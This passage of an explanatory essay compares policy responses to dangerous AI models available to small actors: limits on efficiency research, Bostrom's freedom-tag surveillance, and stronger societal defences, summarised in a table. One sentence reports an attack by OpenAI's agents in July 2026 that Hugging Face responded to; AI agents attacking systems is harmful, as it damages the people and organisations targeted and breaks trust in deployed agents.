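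Restricting research would slow the arrival of such models. Barnett's proposed regime would limit work that makes AI more capable in general or helps people train models on scattered hardware. In the earlier example, a small actor with $2.6 million could train a dangerous model after 2.4 years if methods improved 10-fold a year. If restrictions cut the rate to 1.57-fold, the wait would be about 12 years.

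Those extra years would be valuable only if large developers also stopped releasing dangerous weights. The restrictions would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work, and Barnett thinks this might be feasible because few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. But some researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections. AI systems that do research would make the interviews much less useful, and leading developers already use AI for a growing share of their research. Once someone publishes an efficient method, it's also about as hard to take back as a model's weights.

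The restrictions also face a serious objection in principle. They would hold back a great deal of useful work, because the methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train do the same for a medical model or a translator. Bostrom doubts that the world could give up technological progress in general, and prefers to slow particular dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Research on training efficiency doesn't fit neatly into either group.

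### Watching everyone

Bostrom examines a more extreme response, which is to reliably stop individuals before they act. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from easily available materials. He argues that civilisation would probably not survive this without such prevention.

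To show what that might take, Bostrom imagines that everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert a human officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculated that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

The easier it is to cause a catastrophe, the more complete the surveillance would need to be. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who each had a 0.1% chance of causing one, stopping 90% of them would lower the probability of at least one success from 63% to about 10%, so even imperfect policing would help a lot. But if each had a 10% chance, stopping 90% would still leave 100 people, and at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. The police would have to stop 999 of the 1,000 to bring the probability down to 10%.

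Bostrom does not recommend building such a system now, and warns that a government could use it to make tyranny permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly warns that AI-run surveillance could support a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. Such a regime might itself be a catastrophe, and a more likely one than the catastrophe the surveillance was meant to prevent. The system would also have to cover nearly every country, since a group could otherwise move to one that refused to join.

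Even total surveillance would probably miss a startup that trains a misaligned model by accident, because its staff would have nothing to hide.

### Strengthening defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand misuse than try to stop AI from spreading. They argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because it has no information about what the user will do with the answer. An email that is harmless when a shop sends it may be fraud when a criminal does. They therefore want most defences placed where the harm would occur, for example in email filters and web browsers. These defences work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none.

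Better defences can also make a delay more useful. In the earlier example of a flaw in a million computers, a third of the remaining owners installed the fix each month, and about 88,000 computers were still vulnerable after six months. If half installed it each month, about 16,000 would still be vulnerable. At the slower rate, it would take more than ten months to reach that number. Faster updates would therefore have the same effect as holding back an open-weight model for another four months, without restricting anyone's access to AI.

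Defenders can also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*. A company under attack may prefer a model it can run privately, so that it can examine stolen passwords and malicious code without sending them to anyone else.

*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that attackers have a lasting advantage in some fields, including biology. Many power and water systems run old software that operators can't update, because the system must never stop or the software's maker no longer exists. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly because institutions take time to adopt it, but a criminal group can adopt a new model the day it comes out.

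Societies usually improve their defences after smaller failures, as banks do after each fraud and software companies do after each break-in. But the first successful attack with an engineered virus could kill millions of people, so defences against biological weapons have to exist before there is much evidence that they are needed. Governments find this kind of spending hard to justify.

Some such defences are fairly simple, such as masks and clean indoor air, which give some protection against an airborne virus that nobody has identified yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends stockpiling protective equipment and making critical infrastructure more robust, and says that keeping AI away from terrorists only gives governments time to take these steps. Here it is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than their disagreement about open weights suggests.

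### Which response suits which route

The responses differ in how much they would hinder each of the three routes open to a small actor.

| Response | Using a released model | Modifying one | Training a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back dangerous weights | Strong for future models, useless for those already public | The same, if tests include fine-tuning | Weak, though it removes a model to learn from |
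| Limits on small clusters | Some effect on the largest models | Weak, because it can take only hours on one server | Strong, because it takes many chips for weeks or months |
| Limits on efficiency research | Weak | Weak, because cheap methods are already public | Strong while the limits hold |
| Broad surveillance | Strong in theory, at a very high cost to freedom | The same, but it would miss accidents | The same, but it would miss accidents |
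| Stronger defences | Good against hacking and fraud, weaker against new viruses | The same | The same |

Training a new model is the slowest of these routes and the one that limits on chips and research affect most. These limits are expensive ways to block a route that small actors have little reason to take while they can download strong models. Holding back dangerous weights would affect the two easier routes and involve far fewer people, so it makes sense to try that first.

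Stronger defences are the most practical response to models that are already public. A criminal who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November can keep it whatever Moonshot or any government decides later. But companies can still fix the flaws it finds, and DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders.
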